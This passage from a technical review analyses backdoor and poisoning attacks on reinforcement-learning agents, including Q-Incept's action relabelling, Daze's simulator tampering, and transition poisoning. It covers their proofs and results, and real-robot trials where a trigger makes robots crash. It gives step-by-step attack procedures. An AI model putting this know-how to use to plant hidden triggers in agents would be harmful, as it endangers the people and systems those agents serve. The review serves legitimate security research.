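Without relabelling, the same limits kept the target action's value at 1 or less. With relabelling, both actions appear to lead to Prosper, so the states they lead to no longer differ in value. The difference between the two actions' values therefore doesn't depend on the discount factor. At γ = 0.99, the target action is worth 100 and the ordinary action 99.

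Inception still has to change rewards, though only within their natural limits. If the attacker had left the reward at 0, both actions would be worth 9 and the agent would have no reason to prefer either. The live swap that Liu and Lai considered and rejected needs no false rewards because it also gives the ordinary action the target action's bad outcome, so the agent learns that the target action is worth 9 and the ordinary action 0.

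### How Q-Incept selects and edits steps

To find steps that went well, the attacker trains its own DQN on the agent's unaltered experience. This gives an estimate Q̂ of how good each action is in each state. Rathbun and colleagues score a step by comparing its value with an average:

$$F(s,a) = \hat{Q}(s,a) - \mathbb{E}_{s',a'}\big[\hat{Q}(s',a')\big]$$

The average depends on how the agent usually behaves. The attacker approximates this from Q̂, so it doesn't need to read the victim's network. The formula averages over states as well as actions, so F is not quite the advantage, and a step may score well partly because the agent was already in a good state.

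After each episode, the attack works as follows:

1. The attacker updates its record of the highest and lowest rewards seen so far.
2. It selects a fixed share of the steps at random, favouring those whose scores are far from zero in either direction.
3. It adds the trigger to each selected step, and relabels the action as the target action if the score is positive.
4. It sets the reward to the highest value seen if the recorded action is now the target action, and to the lowest if it is not.
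5. It adjusts the reward of the previous step to cancel the effect of this change, as far as the limits allow.

Steps with negative scores keep their original action. From these steps, the agent learns to associate non-target actions with bad outcomes when the trigger is present, much as it does from the −1 penalty in TrojDRL.

The attacker's estimates are close to random at first, so the attacker changes nothing until 4% to 10% of training has passed. Training a second network also takes computing time. On Q\*bert, training ran at 730 steps per second under Q-Incept, compared with 1,038 under SleeperNets.

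Q-Incept succeeded 100% of the time on Q\*bert, Frogger, Pacman, Breakout and Safety Car, with the trigger in 0.1% to 0.3% of training steps. On Q\*bert, it succeeded 98% of the time at a poisoning rate of 0.03%, but only 21% of the time at 0.01%.

The attacker must be able to read rewards as well as change them, because rewards are how the attacker learns which actions are good. When Rathbun and colleagues tested Daze on tasks with continuous actions in 2026, they left Q-Incept out of the comparison because its method involves picking the best action from a finite list. They judged that extending it to continuous actions would need separate research.

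### The two theorems and their assumptions

The theorems behind Q-Incept describe an idealised environment that intervenes while the agent is playing. If the agent chooses the target action in a triggered state, the environment carries out the best available action instead, and the agent receives a bonus. If it chooses another action, the environment carries out that action but may reduce the reward.

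The first theorem shows that the target action is the best choice in every triggered state, whatever policy the agent follows elsewhere. The second shows that a policy is optimal in the ordinary states of the tampered task if and only if it is optimal in the original task.

Like the theorems for SleeperNets, these theorems assume that triggered states never occur naturally and that each ordinary state has its own triggered version. They do not establish whether a deep learning algorithm will find the best policy. Rathbun and colleagues also assume that the environment can determine exactly which action is best under the agent's current policy.

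The size of the bonus needs some care. As in SleeperNets, the attacker has to cancel the effect on earlier states, here by subtracting γ times the bonus from the previous reward. But the previous reward can't fall below the lower limit L. If that reward was r̂, the largest bonus that the attacker can fully cancel is

$$\frac{\hat{r} - L}{\gamma}$$

and the bonus must also keep the new reward below the upper limit. With γ = 0.9 and L = 0, a bonus of 1 requires a previous reward of at least 0.9.

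The comparison of 10 with 9 assumes the full bonus of 1, which seems harmless when the agent begins at Start and has no earlier reward to correct. If another state came before Start and gave a reward of 0, the formal rule would allow no bonus. It also couldn't penalise the ordinary action, whose reward is already at the minimum, so both actions would be worth 9. The proof doesn't cover this tie because it drops the limits on the altered rewards as a simplification. With the limits in place, the theorem guarantees only that no action beats the target action.

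The second theorem relies on the fact that the environment's help can only raise a policy's value. A policy that is optimal in the tampered task gains nothing from this help because it already chooses the best action, so its value in ordinary states is the same in both tasks.

One direction of the published proof wrongly assumes that no policy does better in the tampered task than in the original. A poor policy can, because the environment sometimes corrects its mistakes. The theorem still holds if the comparison is with the best policy in the tampered task. That policy has the same value in both tasks, so an optimal policy for the original task does at least as well.

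Q-Incept departs from the formal rule by setting rewards to the highest or lowest value seen, even when it can't fully cancel the effect on the previous step, so the second theorem doesn't strictly cover it. Rathbun and colleagues found that this change made the backdoor more reliable and kept the agent's ordinary returns similar.

### When editing records matches the proof

The Q-Incept attacker can't control executed actions, so it tries to produce the same data by editing records. Rathbun and colleagues still list Q-Incept in an appendix table as having guaranteed success under limited rewards, but the guarantee applies to the idealised environment.

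For a single step at Start, both methods store identical data if the attacker sets the same reward. Each records the triggered state, the target action and a move to Prosper.

Replacing the recorded action with the target action works only if the agent took the best action. Q-Incept relabels any selected step that has a positive score, so the target action may get credit for an outcome that was good but not the best. The score depends on the action's estimated value, not on the step's actual outcome, so the attacker at least isn't selecting lucky outcomes.

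The full sets of records also differ between the idealised environment and Q-Incept. In the idealised environment, an agent that chooses the ordinary action at triggered Start still reaches Prosper, and the record pairs the ordinary action with that outcome. Q-Incept relabels such steps when it selects them. With accurate scores, the ordinary action would never appear with the trigger at Start, and the network would have to evaluate that action using what it learned without the trigger.

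A less helpful difference arises when the agent chooses the target action itself, which at Start ends the episode. If Q-Incept selects that step, it adds the trigger and raises the reward to 1, but it can't undo the ending, so the target action is worth only 1 in that record. If a tenth of the target-action records at triggered Start were like this, their average value would be 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 1 = 9.1. If a fifth were, it would be 8.2, less than the ordinary action's 9. An agent that has learned its task will rarely choose the target action there, so the problem should mainly affect early training.

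The two methods also differ in whether the agent responds to the trigger during training. In the idealised environment it does, and the environment shields it from the consequences. Under Q-Incept, the agent doesn't act on the backdoor until someone shows it the trigger after training. If it saw the trigger and took the target action during training, it would produce fewer good outcomes for the attacker to relabel.

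### Learners that use fresh episodes

An on-policy algorithm such as PPO stores the old policy's probability of choosing the recorded action, along with the observation, action, reward and next state. During an update, it divides the new policy's probability of that action by the stored probability, and limits how far this ratio can move the policy.

In the idealised environment, the agent chooses the target action, so the stored probability is correct. After Q-Incept relabels a step, the stored probability is still that of a different action, given an observation without the trigger. Suppose the agent chose the ordinary action at Start with probability 98%, but would choose the target action at triggered Start with probability 2%. Using 98% instead of 2% would change the ratio by a factor of 49.

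Rathbun and colleagues don't say whether Q-Incept corrects this probability. If it does, the attacker must know how the policy network responds to the triggered observation, and must also be able to change the stored probability. Their threat model lists only states, actions and rewards. The attack worked against PPO in their experiments, but it's unclear exactly what access it needs.

DQN stores no such probabilities, but it keeps records for much longer. A step the attacker edited early in training may become less useful as the agent's policy and the attacker's estimates change. In a preliminary test on Q\*bert, Rathbun and colleagues therefore edited records after DQN had drawn them from the replay buffer for an update. The attack success rate was 93% at a poisoning rate of 0.5% and 89% at 1%, and the agents' ordinary scores were close to normal. This method requires access to the batches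 throughout training, whereas an attacker targeting PPO can edit each episode once.

### Removing the relabelling

Rathbun and colleagues tested whether relabelling was responsible for the results by removing it and keeping the rest of Q-Incept, including the way it selects steps and sets rewards. They ran this version on CAGE-2, the network-defence task, where the target action was to do nothing. With the trigger in 1% of training steps, the full attack succeeded 93% of the time on average, but the version without relabelling stayed below 5%.

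This is good evidence that relabelling matters in CAGE-2, because it is the only difference between the two versions. Relabelling probably matters less in a task like Breakout, where SleeperNets succeeded under the same limits on rewards without relabelling any actions.

In CAGE-2, the full attack also succeeded only about 30% of the time at a poisoning rate of 0.5%, but 100% of the time at 1.5%. Rathbun and colleagues suspect that the task is hard to attack because it has many actions and doing nothing is always a poor choice.

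Rathbun and colleagues also found that, in most tasks, Q-Incept changed the recorded action in about half of the steps it poisoned. At a poisoning rate of 0.3%, about 0.15% of all training records therefore contained a false action. In CAGE-2, the share of poisoned steps with a changed action rose from about 50% early in training to about 87% at the end. They think that good and bad actions differed more in value there than in the other tasks, and that the agent increasingly chose the good ones, which gave the attacker more good outcomes to relabel.

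### Why Highway Merge is harder

Highway Merge was the only task where Q-Incept's average success rate never reached 90%. The attack succeeded there 62% of the time when the trigger appeared in 10% of training steps, and 53% of the time when it appeared in 7.5%. Results varied widely between training runs, with a standard deviation of more than 20 percentage points in both cases.

Rathbun and colleagues suggest three reasons. The first two, which also hamper SleeperNets, are that the task has only positive rewards and that merging right can cause a crash that ends the episode. The third is that agents learn the task quickly, which gives the attacker little time to work out which actions are good. Training lasted only 100,000 steps, compared with 3 million to 40 million in the other tasks, and the attacker spent the first 10,000 steps making its estimates before it poisoned anything.

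A further experiment suggests that lack of time was the main problem. Rathbun and colleagues gave the attacker a Q-function already fully trained on the clean task. The attack's average success rate rose to 93%, although the limits on rewards and the penalty for crashing had not changed. Better estimates would help the attacker avoid attributing poor outcomes to the target action.

The stronger version of Q-Incept needs prior access to the clean task, much as BadRL does. Without that access, Q-Incept has to estimate which actions are good from the same training run it is poisoning, and a short run may end before those estimates are accurate.

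## Changing the environment and leaving rewards untouched

Q-Incept has to read rewards to find good actions and change those rewards to favor the target action. An attacker who controls the environment may be unable to do either, but still determines what happens after each action. That can be enough to plant a backdoor, because the agent's estimate of an action's value depends partly on what follows it.

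*Vulnerability-Aware Poisoning Mechanism for Online RL with Unknown Dynamics* (2020) illustrates environment poisoning with a mouse learning to find cheese in a maze. Someone adds a second piece of cheese during training and later removes it, but the mouse keeps looking for it.

In transition poisoning, the attacker changes which state follows an action. This is a broader power than changing the executed action because, as Rangi and colleagues point out, an attacker who swaps actions can only produce outcomes that some available action would have produced.

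### Imposing a policy through transitions

*Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning* (Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues, 2020) compares attackers who change rewards with attackers who change transitions. Both kinds of attacker know the task but not the agent's learning algorithm. They want a target policy to earn a higher average reward than any other policy, by a margin ε.

An attacker who can set rewards of any size always succeeds, but one who can change only transitions may fail. For example, if every state and action gives the same reward, it makes no difference where the agent goes.

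To attack through transitions, Rakhsha and colleagues pick the state where an agent following the target policy has the worst prospects. They then make competing actions lead to this "sink state" more often. Leaving out a small correction, they prove that the attack is possible if every action a that competes with the target action a† satisfies

$$\big[R(s,a^\dagger) + \mathbb{E}\,V(s')\big] - \big[R(s,a) + V_{\min}\big] \ \ge\ \varepsilon\,(1 + D)$$

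Here V is a state's value under the target policy, s′ is the state that a† leads to, and V_min is the value of the sink state. D is the longest average travel time between any two states under that policy. The condition requires the target action and what follows it to be worth more than the other action followed by the worst state in the task. Meeting this condition is enough for the attack to work, but an attack may still work without it.

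In a simulated task with four states, changing transitions could not produce a margin above 0.85, while changing rewards always worked. *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks* (2020) is an extended version of this work that lets the attacker change transitions and rewards together and covers more kinds of learner, including Q-learning.

The sink-state idea would not plant a backdoor at Start because nothing there is worse than the target action, which is why Liu and Lai's attack fails there too. To plant one, the attacker would also have to improve the outcome of the target action.

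To limit tampering, Rakhsha and colleagues don't let the attacker alter the outcomes of target actions in their main attack on online learners. In their simulations, attackers who altered these outcomes as well as those of other actions had to keep interfering for as long as training lasted. When attackers left the outcomes of target actions unchanged, the average interference per step fell towards zero.

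### Training alongside the attacker's agent

An attacker may also influence training by controlling another agent in the simulator, without changing the simulator itself. *Implicit Poisoning Attacks in Two-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Mohammadi, Nöther and colleagues, 2023) studies a victim that learns to respond to a second agent. The attacker changes the outcomes of the victim's actions by changing how the second agent behaves, while trying to stay close to that agent's usual behaviour.

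An attacker who can change the environment but not the rewards has much less control than one who can change rewards. Suppose the victim can pick a, pick b or do nothing, while a second agent picks a or b. The victim earns 1 for matching the second agent, 0 for failing to match, and r, which is between 0 and 1, for doing nothing. If the attacker makes the second agent pick a with probability p, the victim earns p on average by picking a and 1 − p by picking b. One of these is always at least 0.5, so the attacker can't make doing nothing the best choice unless r is above 0.5. An attacker with unlimited write access to rewards could raise r above 1.

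Mohammadi and colleagues also prove that deciding whether such an attack is possible is NP-hard, so probably no efficient method works for every task. They still found successful attacks in several small tasks. In one, the victim managed a warehouse's stock while a second agent, controlled by the attacker, set demand. The attack became harder when the attacker controlled the second agent's behaviour only part of the time.

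In two further tasks, the agents used neural networks and moved around near a goal. The attacker's target policy was for the victim to stop at a certain distance from the goal. The attacker first trained against its own copy of the victim. Mohammadi and colleagues then trained new victims alongside the finished attacker. When success was given enough weight, the attacker brought these victims closer to the target policy than simple hand-written strategies did.

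Rakhsha's and Mohammadi's attackers impose a policy on the agent in normal operation without using a trigger, so these are policy replacement attacks. *Fox in the Henhouse* (2026) reports a backdoor planted through a second agent. The victim trains with a policy supplied by a third party, which influences the data only through legitimate interactions with the environment. With 3% of the data corrupted, the attack's best success rate was above 90%, and it cut victims' returns by 80%.

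### How Daze makes the target action look safe

Daze (Rathbun et al., 2026) plants a backdoor through the simulator. The attacker can do this without reading or changing rewards, and without knowing what task the victim will set.

During training, the simulator behaves as follows:

1. It normally carries out the agent's actions faithfully. In a small share of steps, it adds the trigger to the state it returns.
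2. If the agent responds with the target action, the simulator does not carry it out. It returns the same state without the trigger, and the agent chooses again.
3. If the agent responds with any other action, the simulator carries out random actions for several steps, whatever the agent chooses.
4. When this spell ends, the simulator returns to normal.

Rathbun and colleagues call an agent in the third situation "dazed". While the agent is dazed, the simulator marks its observations with a pattern different from the trigger. Without this pattern, the agent would probably learn that its actions have unreliable results in ordinary states too.

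The rewards are honest throughout, but random actions usually earn low ones, so the agent learns that ignoring the trigger is costly.

At triggered Start, with γ = 0.9, an agent that takes the target action gets ordinary Start back. It can then take the ordinary action and collect the usual 9. If it ignores the trigger, the simulator picks one of the two actions at random. Half the time the agent reaches Prosper, and half the time the episode ends, so ignoring the trigger is worth

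$$\tfrac{1}{2}\times 9 + \tfrac{1}{2}\times 0 = 4.5$$

The agent therefore prefers the target action, 9 to 4.5. After training, the agent takes the target action when it sees the trigger, but nobody intercepts the action, so the agent loses everything.

In the proofs for Q-Incept, the target action also leads to the outcome of a better action. However, the proofs rely on false rewards to make the target action more valuable than the other actions, while Daze makes every other action worse.

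The figure of 9 applies to an idealised version in which the simulator immediately carries out the action the agent would have chosen without the trigger. The real simulator can't look up that action, so it returns the ordinary state and waits for the agent to choose, which takes an extra step. If the victim's code gives no reward for that step, obeying is worth 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, still well above 4.5. At Start, the delay would defeat the attack only if γ were one half or less.

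Choosing the target action may also directly reduce the agent's reward by a small amount. If the victim's reward formula penalises large motor commands, it may penalise the target action even though the simulator never executes it.

### What the theorems assume

Daze depends on random behaviour being worse than good behaviour. Rathbun and colleagues call a policy "reasonable" if, in every state, it does better than taking one random action and then continuing as before:

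$$V_\pi(s) > \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a} Q_\pi(s,a)$$

where |A| is the number of actions. They assume that for every unreasonable policy, some reasonable policy has a higher value in every state.

The formal assumption is stronger than Rathbun and colleagues' explanation of it, though they describe it as fairly weak. Suppose a task has two stages and the agent never returns to the first. A policy that acts randomly in the first stage and perfectly in the second is clearly unreasonable, but no policy can beat it in the second stage, so the formal assumption fails.

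The proofs require only the weaker claim that an optimal policy does better than random choice in every state. This holds whenever each state has at least one action worse than the best.

Under this assumption, Rathbun and colleagues prove two theorems about the idealised attack:

- A policy that is optimal in the tampered task takes the target action in every triggered state.
- Such a policy is also optimal in the original task.

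A short argument shows why. Let V* and Q* be the values in the original task under the best possible play. An agent that obeys the trigger carries on from the ordinary state, which is worth V*(s). If it ignores the trigger, the first random action is worth at most the average of Q* over all actions, and any further random actions can only reduce this. Therefore

$$\text{value of ignoring} \ \le\ \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_a Q^*(s,a) \ <\ V^*(s) = \text{value of obeying}$$

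An agent that always takes the attacker's target action when the trigger appears is never dazed, so the attack does not change its expected return in ordinary states. The best behaviour in those states is therefore also unchanged.

These theorems have the same limits as those for SleeperNets and Q-Incept. They also require dazed states to be distinct from ordinary ones, and they do not cover the extra step in the practical version.

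### When random actions do no harm

The task with Start and Prosper violates the assumption. In Prosper, the agent receives +1 at every step whatever it does, so random actions don't reduce its reward. If the trigger appears there, obeying it and ignoring it both have a value of 10, so training doesn't favor the target action. The attack still works when the trigger appears at Start.

Rathbun and colleagues argue that such exceptions matter little in practice. For example, an agent choosing between two equally long routes can choose at random without harm, but it keeps acting randomly in later states, where doing so probably will cause harm. In the practical version, the random actions eventually stop, so any harm must occur before then or result from the state they leave the agent in.

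Choosing at random is as good as choosing the best action only when all actions are equally good. The assumption fails in that case, but the attacker loses little because the target action would do no damage anyway.

A harder case is a state where the target action is unsafe and nearly every other action is safe. Suppose one of an agent's 18 actions ruins the episode. An agent acting at random for one step would pick it about 6% of the time, so ignoring the trigger once would carry only a small penalty. If the same action remained ruinous for eight random steps, the chance of picking it at least once would be 37%. This is one reason to expect longer spells of random actions to work better.

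### Results in simulation

Rathbun and colleagues tested Daze on PPO agents in three MuJoCo robot tasks, four Atari games and two robot tasks of their own. In the MuJoCo tasks, the target action set every motor command to −1, which makes the robot fall over or stop moving. An agent with continuous actions counted as taking the target action if every part of its action was within 0.2 of the target.

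The table shows averages over five training runs, with standard deviations for the returns. "Dazed steps" are the additional training steps the agent spent in dazed states.

| Task | Attack success rate | Benign return with Daze | Return of unpoisoned agent | Steps with trigger | Dazed steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half Cheetah | 92.4% | 1,628 ± 100 | 1,736 ± 95 | 1% | 2.0% |
| Hopper | 94.1% | 2,322 ± 345 | 2,085 ± 287 | 1% | 0.3% |
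| Reacher | 98.5% | −5.1 ± 0.7 | −5.4 ± 1.5 | 1% | 0.19% |
| Intersection | 92.3% | 227 ± 14 | 238 ± 2 | 1% | 2.3% |
| Waiter | 93.2% | 393 ± 89 | 441 ± 19 | 1% | 1.7% |
| Q\*bert | 99.3% | 18,052 ± 883 | 17,322 ± 1,773 | 0.3% | 0.12% |
| Frogger | 99.9% | 480 ± 88 | 380 ± 89 | 0.3% | 0.23% |
| Pacman | 99.4% | 592 ± 169 | 629 ± 237 | 0.3% | 0.18% |
| Breakout | 97.6% | 466 ± 31 | 477 ± 9 | 0.3% | 0.19% |

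The success rate was above 92% in every task. Ordinary performance stayed close to normal, although the average return was 6% lower in Half Cheetah and 11% lower in Waiter. Backdoored Waiter agents also varied much more between runs than unpoisoned ones. In Frogger, the backdoored agents scored higher than unpoisoned agents. Rathbun and colleagues suggest that occasional random actions may make an agent more robust, but with five runs and this much variation, the difference could be due to chance.

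In the Atari games, an agent that ignored the trigger was dazed, meaning it took random actions, for eight steps. If the agents had ignored the trigger every time, they would have been dazed for more than 2% of their steps. The actual share was at most 0.23%, so they must have obeyed the trigger at least about 90% of the time across all of training. Dazed steps generally became rarer as the agents learned.

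Agents with continuous actions take longer to find the target action. To guide them, the simulator dazes the agent for longer the further its action is from the target, so the agent benefits from getting closer even before it finds the target action. Even so, Half Cheetah agents spent twice as many steps dazed as they spent looking at the trigger.

In Hopper, the attack succeeded much more often with longer spells. With the trigger in 1% of steps, the success rate rose from 40% at the shortest spell length to 92% at eight times that length. Adding the trigger more often was a less reliable way to raise the success rate. At the longest setting, sixteen times the shortest, raising the trigger's share from 1% to 2% of steps lowered the success rate from 96% to 86%, and the agents' ordinary return fell to about two thirds of normal.

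In the MuJoCo tests, Rathbun and colleagues made the trigger easy to recognise by adding an extra input to the agent's observation to mark triggered and dazed states. The Atari games used a small checkerboard in the corner of the screen, and the two robot tasks used an object in the camera's view. The Atari and robot tasks are more realistic tests of whether a network can learn the distinction.

Daze also worked on two off-policy algorithms, including twin delayed deep deterministic policy gradient (TD3), which handles continuous actions. The attack succeeded against TD3 at least 99.5% of the time in all three MuJoCo tasks. Rathbun and colleagues think TD3 is more vulnerable than PPO because it uses the estimated value of the next state. Once it has learned that dazed states are bad, it immediately lowers its value estimate for any action that leads to one.

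Ordinary returns under TD3 were about normal in Half Cheetah and Reacher. For Hopper, the paper reports the same mean and standard deviation for unpoisoned TD3 and PPO agents. This looks like a copying error, so the Hopper comparison is not informative.

With DQN, the success rate on Q\*bert was 96.5% when the trigger appeared in 0.3% of steps. On Breakout, it was 74% when the trigger appeared in 0.3% of steps, with wide variation between runs, and 90% when it appeared in 1% of steps.

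### The trials on real robots

Rathbun and colleagues built the scenes for the two custom tasks both in simulation and in a laboratory. In Intersection, a small wheeled robot has to let another robot cross before driving on. In Waiter, a larger robot carries a ball on a plate to a table three metres away. Both agents see only images from a depth camera.

The trigger was a plus-shaped object in front of the camera. During training, the simulator slightly varied its size and position. In the laboratory, Rathbun and colleagues cut the shape out of foam and hung it from the ceiling. The target action was accelerating forward in Intersection and accelerating while turning left in Waiter.

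They then ran the trained policies on the physical robots. In videos of runs without the trigger, the first robot waited and crossed safely, and the second carried the ball steadily toward the table. With the trigger, the first robot drove into another robot, and the second spun left, hit a wall and dropped the ball.

The recorded speeds are consistent with the videos. For each task, the paper plots speeds from two runs of the backdoored policy, one with the trigger and one without. The Intersection robot drove forward and almost never turned when the trigger was present. The Waiter robot moved forward in both runs, but turned almost only to the left when the trigger was present.

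These trials show that a backdoor learned in a simulator can work on a physical robot, but not how often it works. The success rates of 92.3% for Intersection and 93.2% for Waiter come from simulation, although the paper lists them under "Real World Environments". Rathbun and colleagues give no success rate or average return for the physical robots.

They also don't describe a physical trial in which an unpoisoned agent faced the foam shape. An unfamiliar object close to the camera might disturb a normally trained robot too. A planted backdoor is the more likely explanation because the response was specific, accelerating in one task and turning left in the other, but a control trial would have tested this directly.

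### Why the impossibility result does not apply

Daze changes executed actions and leaves rewards alone, but Rangi and colleagues proved that changing actions alone can fail when rewards are bounded. *Efficient Adversarial Attacks on Online Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) also describes limits on action-only and reward-only attacks against several learning agents, and discusses an attack that combines the two.

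The results are consistent because Rangi and colleagues let their attacker intervene only when the agent disobeys. Under that rule, Daze would fail at triggered Start because the simulator could at best make both choices worth 0.

Daze intervenes whether or not the agent takes the target action. When the agent takes it, the simulator protects it from the action's harmful effects, so the attacker only has to make other choices worse than normal play. The attacker doesn't have to make them worse than the target action's usual effects, even though that action may be the worst one available.

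The same difference appears in the task Rangi and colleagues used for their proof, where staying earns 0.25 in the first state and 0.6 in the second, and switching always earns 1. Suppose the trigger appears at the start of a two-step episode in the first state, and the target action is to stay. Under the idealised version of Daze, an agent that chooses to stay gets the result of its normal play, which is to switch twice and earn 2. If it ignores the trigger and both steps are random, it earns about 1.34 on average. Staying is therefore the better choice, even though the attacker has changed no rewards.

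Rangi and colleagues imposed their rule to keep total tampering small. A backdoor attacker can tamper even when the agent already takes the action the attacker wants and still keep the total small, because the trigger appears in only 0.3% or 1% of steps.

Daze adds the trigger at a constant rate and has to respond each time, so its total interference grows in proportion to the length of training. This is faster than in the combined attack that Rangi and colleagues designed. Daze also needs to make the simulator return the same state without moving the task forward, which their attacker cannot do.

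## Whether more access makes a stronger attack

Papers on backdoors often rank threat models by strength. Part of this ranking follows by definition: if one attacker can do everything another can, it can run the other's attack unchanged, so its best attack is at least as good. This condition applies to every part of the access level, including timing, limits and prior knowledge.

This argument doesn't show how much the extra access helps, and sometimes it doesn't help at all. For example, when rewards are limited at triggered Start, an attack on observations and rewards still fails if the attacker can also force actions, but it works if the attacker can also rewrite the recorded action.

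The argument also applies only to the best possible attack, and a published attack may be far from that. When Rathbun and colleagues compared attacks in 2024, they used versions of TrojDRL and BadRL that changed only observations and rewards. The BadRL attacker also had a network trained on the clean task, yet BadRL did worse than TrojDRL on all six tasks. BadRL's success rate was 47% on Q\*bert and 0.2% on Highway Merge, compared with 98% and 57% for TrojDRL. The BadRL attacker could have ignored its network and copied TrojDRL, but it poisoned only the most damaging states. In Highway Merge, it found so few of these that it rarely poisoned anything.

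A higher poisoning rate can backfire in the same way. In Highway Merge, weak TrojDRL's success rate rose from 57% to 92% when the attacker poisoned 2.5% of steps instead of 0.5%. At 5% it fell to 84%, and the benign return dropped to 65% of normal. (The appendix table with these figures swaps the TrojDRL and BadRL labels, as the paper's main text makes clear.) An attacker allowed to poison 5% of steps could stop at 2.5%, but not in an experiment that fixes the rate.

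Many access levels can't be ranked against each other. The attackers in SleeperNets and Daze, for example, each have access that the other lacks, so neither can run the other's attack. A developer with total control, as in BackdooRL, has the most access and could run both.

Attackers who change the same signals can still have different success rates. In one 2024 test on Highway Merge, SleeperNets and weak TrojDRL used the same fixed bonus and penalty. With a bonus of 10, SleeperNets succeeded 84% of the time and TrojDRL 4%. With a bonus of 40, the figures were 100% and 57%. Rathbun and colleagues attribute the gap to the outer-loop attacker's ability to wait for the episode to end. That is probably part of the reason, but SleeperNets also corrected the reward of the previous step, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of timing.

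### One attack on Q\*bert, three results

TrojDRL's results on Q\*bert show that readers can learn little about what was tested from an attack's name. In all three of their papers, Rathbun and colleagues ran TrojDRL against PPO agents, with a checkerboard trigger and moving right as the target action.

| | SleeperNets study (2024) | Q-Incept study (2025) | Daze study (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | Weak | Forces actions | Forces actions, according to the listed settings |
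| False rewards | ±5, no limit | ±100, then cut to the range seen so far | ±5, no limit stated |
| Poisoning rate | At most 0.03% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Training runs | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Attack success rate | 98.4% ± 0.5 | 22.5% ± 20.7 | 88.2% ± 6.3 |

The 2025 attacker could force actions and poisoned ten times as many steps as the 2024 attacker, but did far worse. This doesn't contradict the containment argument, because the 2025 attacker faced a limit on rewards that the 2024 attacker did not. That limit is the most likely cause of the weaker result, since SleeperNets also did much worse on this game when Rathbun and colleagues imposed it.

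The 2026 figure is harder to interpret. In 2024, Rathbun and colleagues also tested weak TrojDRL with rewards of ±1 and got 88.2%, with a standard deviation of 6.3 points. The Daze study reports the same two numbers, although its listed settings differ in the version, the size of the rewards, the poisoning rate and the number of runs. The Breakout figures also match, at 98.5% ± 2.0, even though the target action was to move right in 2024 and to stand still in 2026.

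Two such coincidences are unlikely, so the 2026 table probably reuses the older results, though Rathbun and colleagues don't say so. If it does, the 88.2% is a second report of the weak attack at a 0.03% budget, and there is no result on Q\*bert for the strong attack with unlimited rewards.

### Rewards, records and simulators on the same games

The 2025 and 2026 studies can be compared on Q\*bert, Frogger and Pacman, where both used the same learning algorithm, target actions, type of trigger, training length and stated poisoning rate of 0.3%. The table gives attack success rates.

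| Attack and its access to rewards | Study | Q\*bert | Frogger | Pacman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SleeperNets, apparently unlimited | 2026 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| TrojDRL, apparently unlimited | 2026 | 88.2% | 95.7% | 98.6% |
| SleeperNets, within the observed range | 2025 | 55.6% | 0% | 11.3% |
| TrojDRL, within the observed range | 2025 | 22.5% | 4.4% | 13.5% |
| Q-Incept, within the observed range | 2025 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
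| Daze, none | 2026 | 99.3% | 99.9% | 99.4% |

The Daze study doesn't state a reward limit for the competing attacks. It is very unlikely that the earlier limit still applied, because SleeperNets went from 0% to 100% on Frogger at the same poisoning rate.

In these results, when one access level contains another, the attacker with more access does at least as well. SleeperNets recovers if the limit on rewards is removed, or if the limit stays and the attacker can also edit recorded actions, which is roughly the access that Q-Incept has. How much one kind of access helps depends on what else the attacker has. With unlimited rewards, SleeperNets already succeeds every time, so the ability to edit recorded actions can't raise its success rate.

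Daze uses a different kind of access, which doesn't include rewards, yet it still does much better than SleeperNets and TrojDRL do with limited rewards.

In these games, Daze is close behind attacks that can change rewards without limit. Rathbun and colleagues say it outperforms TrojDRL, but in Breakout its success rate was 97.6% and TrojDRL's was 98.5%. They also say that it "greatly out-performs" all earlier methods on average benign return, but their table doesn't support this. In Breakout, Daze agents averaged 466 points, compared with 490 under SleeperNets and 495 under TrojDRL. In Frogger, Daze agents averaged 480, compared with 477 under SleeperNets.

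Another problem with the Q-Incept comparison is the poisoning rate. The Daze study lists 0.3% for every game, but Q-Incept's benign returns in the 2026 table are identical to those from 2025 runs at lower rates, 0.05% in Breakout and 0.1% in the other three games. In the 2025 runs at 0.3%, Q-Incept agents averaged slightly more than Daze agents in Q\*bert (18,381 to 18,052) and slightly less in Pacman (583 to 592). Daze was clearly ahead only in Frogger, 480 to 392.

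The table also gives Daze's success rate in Frogger as 99.9% with a standard deviation of 3.1 points. This is presumably a misprint, because five rates that average 99.9% can't vary that much when none can exceed 100%.

### Continuous actions

Daze leads most clearly in tasks with continuous actions. Neither TrojDRL nor SleeperNets was designed for these, so Rathbun and colleagues built their own continuous versions, TrojDRL-C and SleeperNets-C. They left out Q-Incept.

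| Task | Success: Daze | TrojDRL-C | SleeperNets-C | Benign return: Daze | TrojDRL-C | SleeperNets-C | Unpoisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half Cheetah | 92.4% | 20.3% | 3.3% | 1,628 | 604 | 1,511 | 1,736 |
| Hopper | 94.1% | 25.6% | 7.5% | 2,322 | 985 | 1,932 | 2,085 |
| Reacher | 98.5% | 65.5% | 0% | −5.1 | −15.8 | −5.3 | −5.4 |
| Intersection | 92.3% | 65.5% | 99.8% | 227 | 224 | 159 | 238 |
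| Waiter | 93.2% | 5.4% | 74.5% | 393 | 375 | 404 | 441 |

SleeperNets-C had a higher attack success rate than Daze in Intersection, but its agents did worse at the ordinary task. Their returns also varied widely, averaging 159 with a standard deviation of 138. In Waiter, its attack success rate had a standard deviation of 49 points, which suggests that the backdoor worked in most runs and failed completely in at least one.

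The strength of the evidence from MuJoCo depends on how good the adapted attacks were. The original attacks give the agent a bonus when its action matches the target. The continuous versions make the false reward proportional to the distance between the action and the target, so the formula as printed would reward the agent more for moving away from the target. The code presumably has the opposite sign, since TrojDRL-C succeeded 65.5% of the time in two tasks. Rathbun and colleagues acknowledge that reward attacks may need better extensions to work reliably with continuous actions.

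Other researchers got much better results from TrojDRL's approach. Ma and colleagues tested its reward rule in the UNIDOOR paper, and so did Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TooBadRL*, which introduces a method for choosing triggers. Both used PPO on robots with the same names, but in the PyBullet simulator. These are the success rates they report for TrojDRL:

| Task | Rathbun and colleagues, MuJoCo | Ma and colleagues, PyBullet | Li and colleagues, PyBullet |
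|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 25.6% | 99.5% | 98.7% |
| Reacher | 65.5% | 99.5% | 92.7% |
| Half Cheetah | 20.3% | 95.2% | 87.2% |

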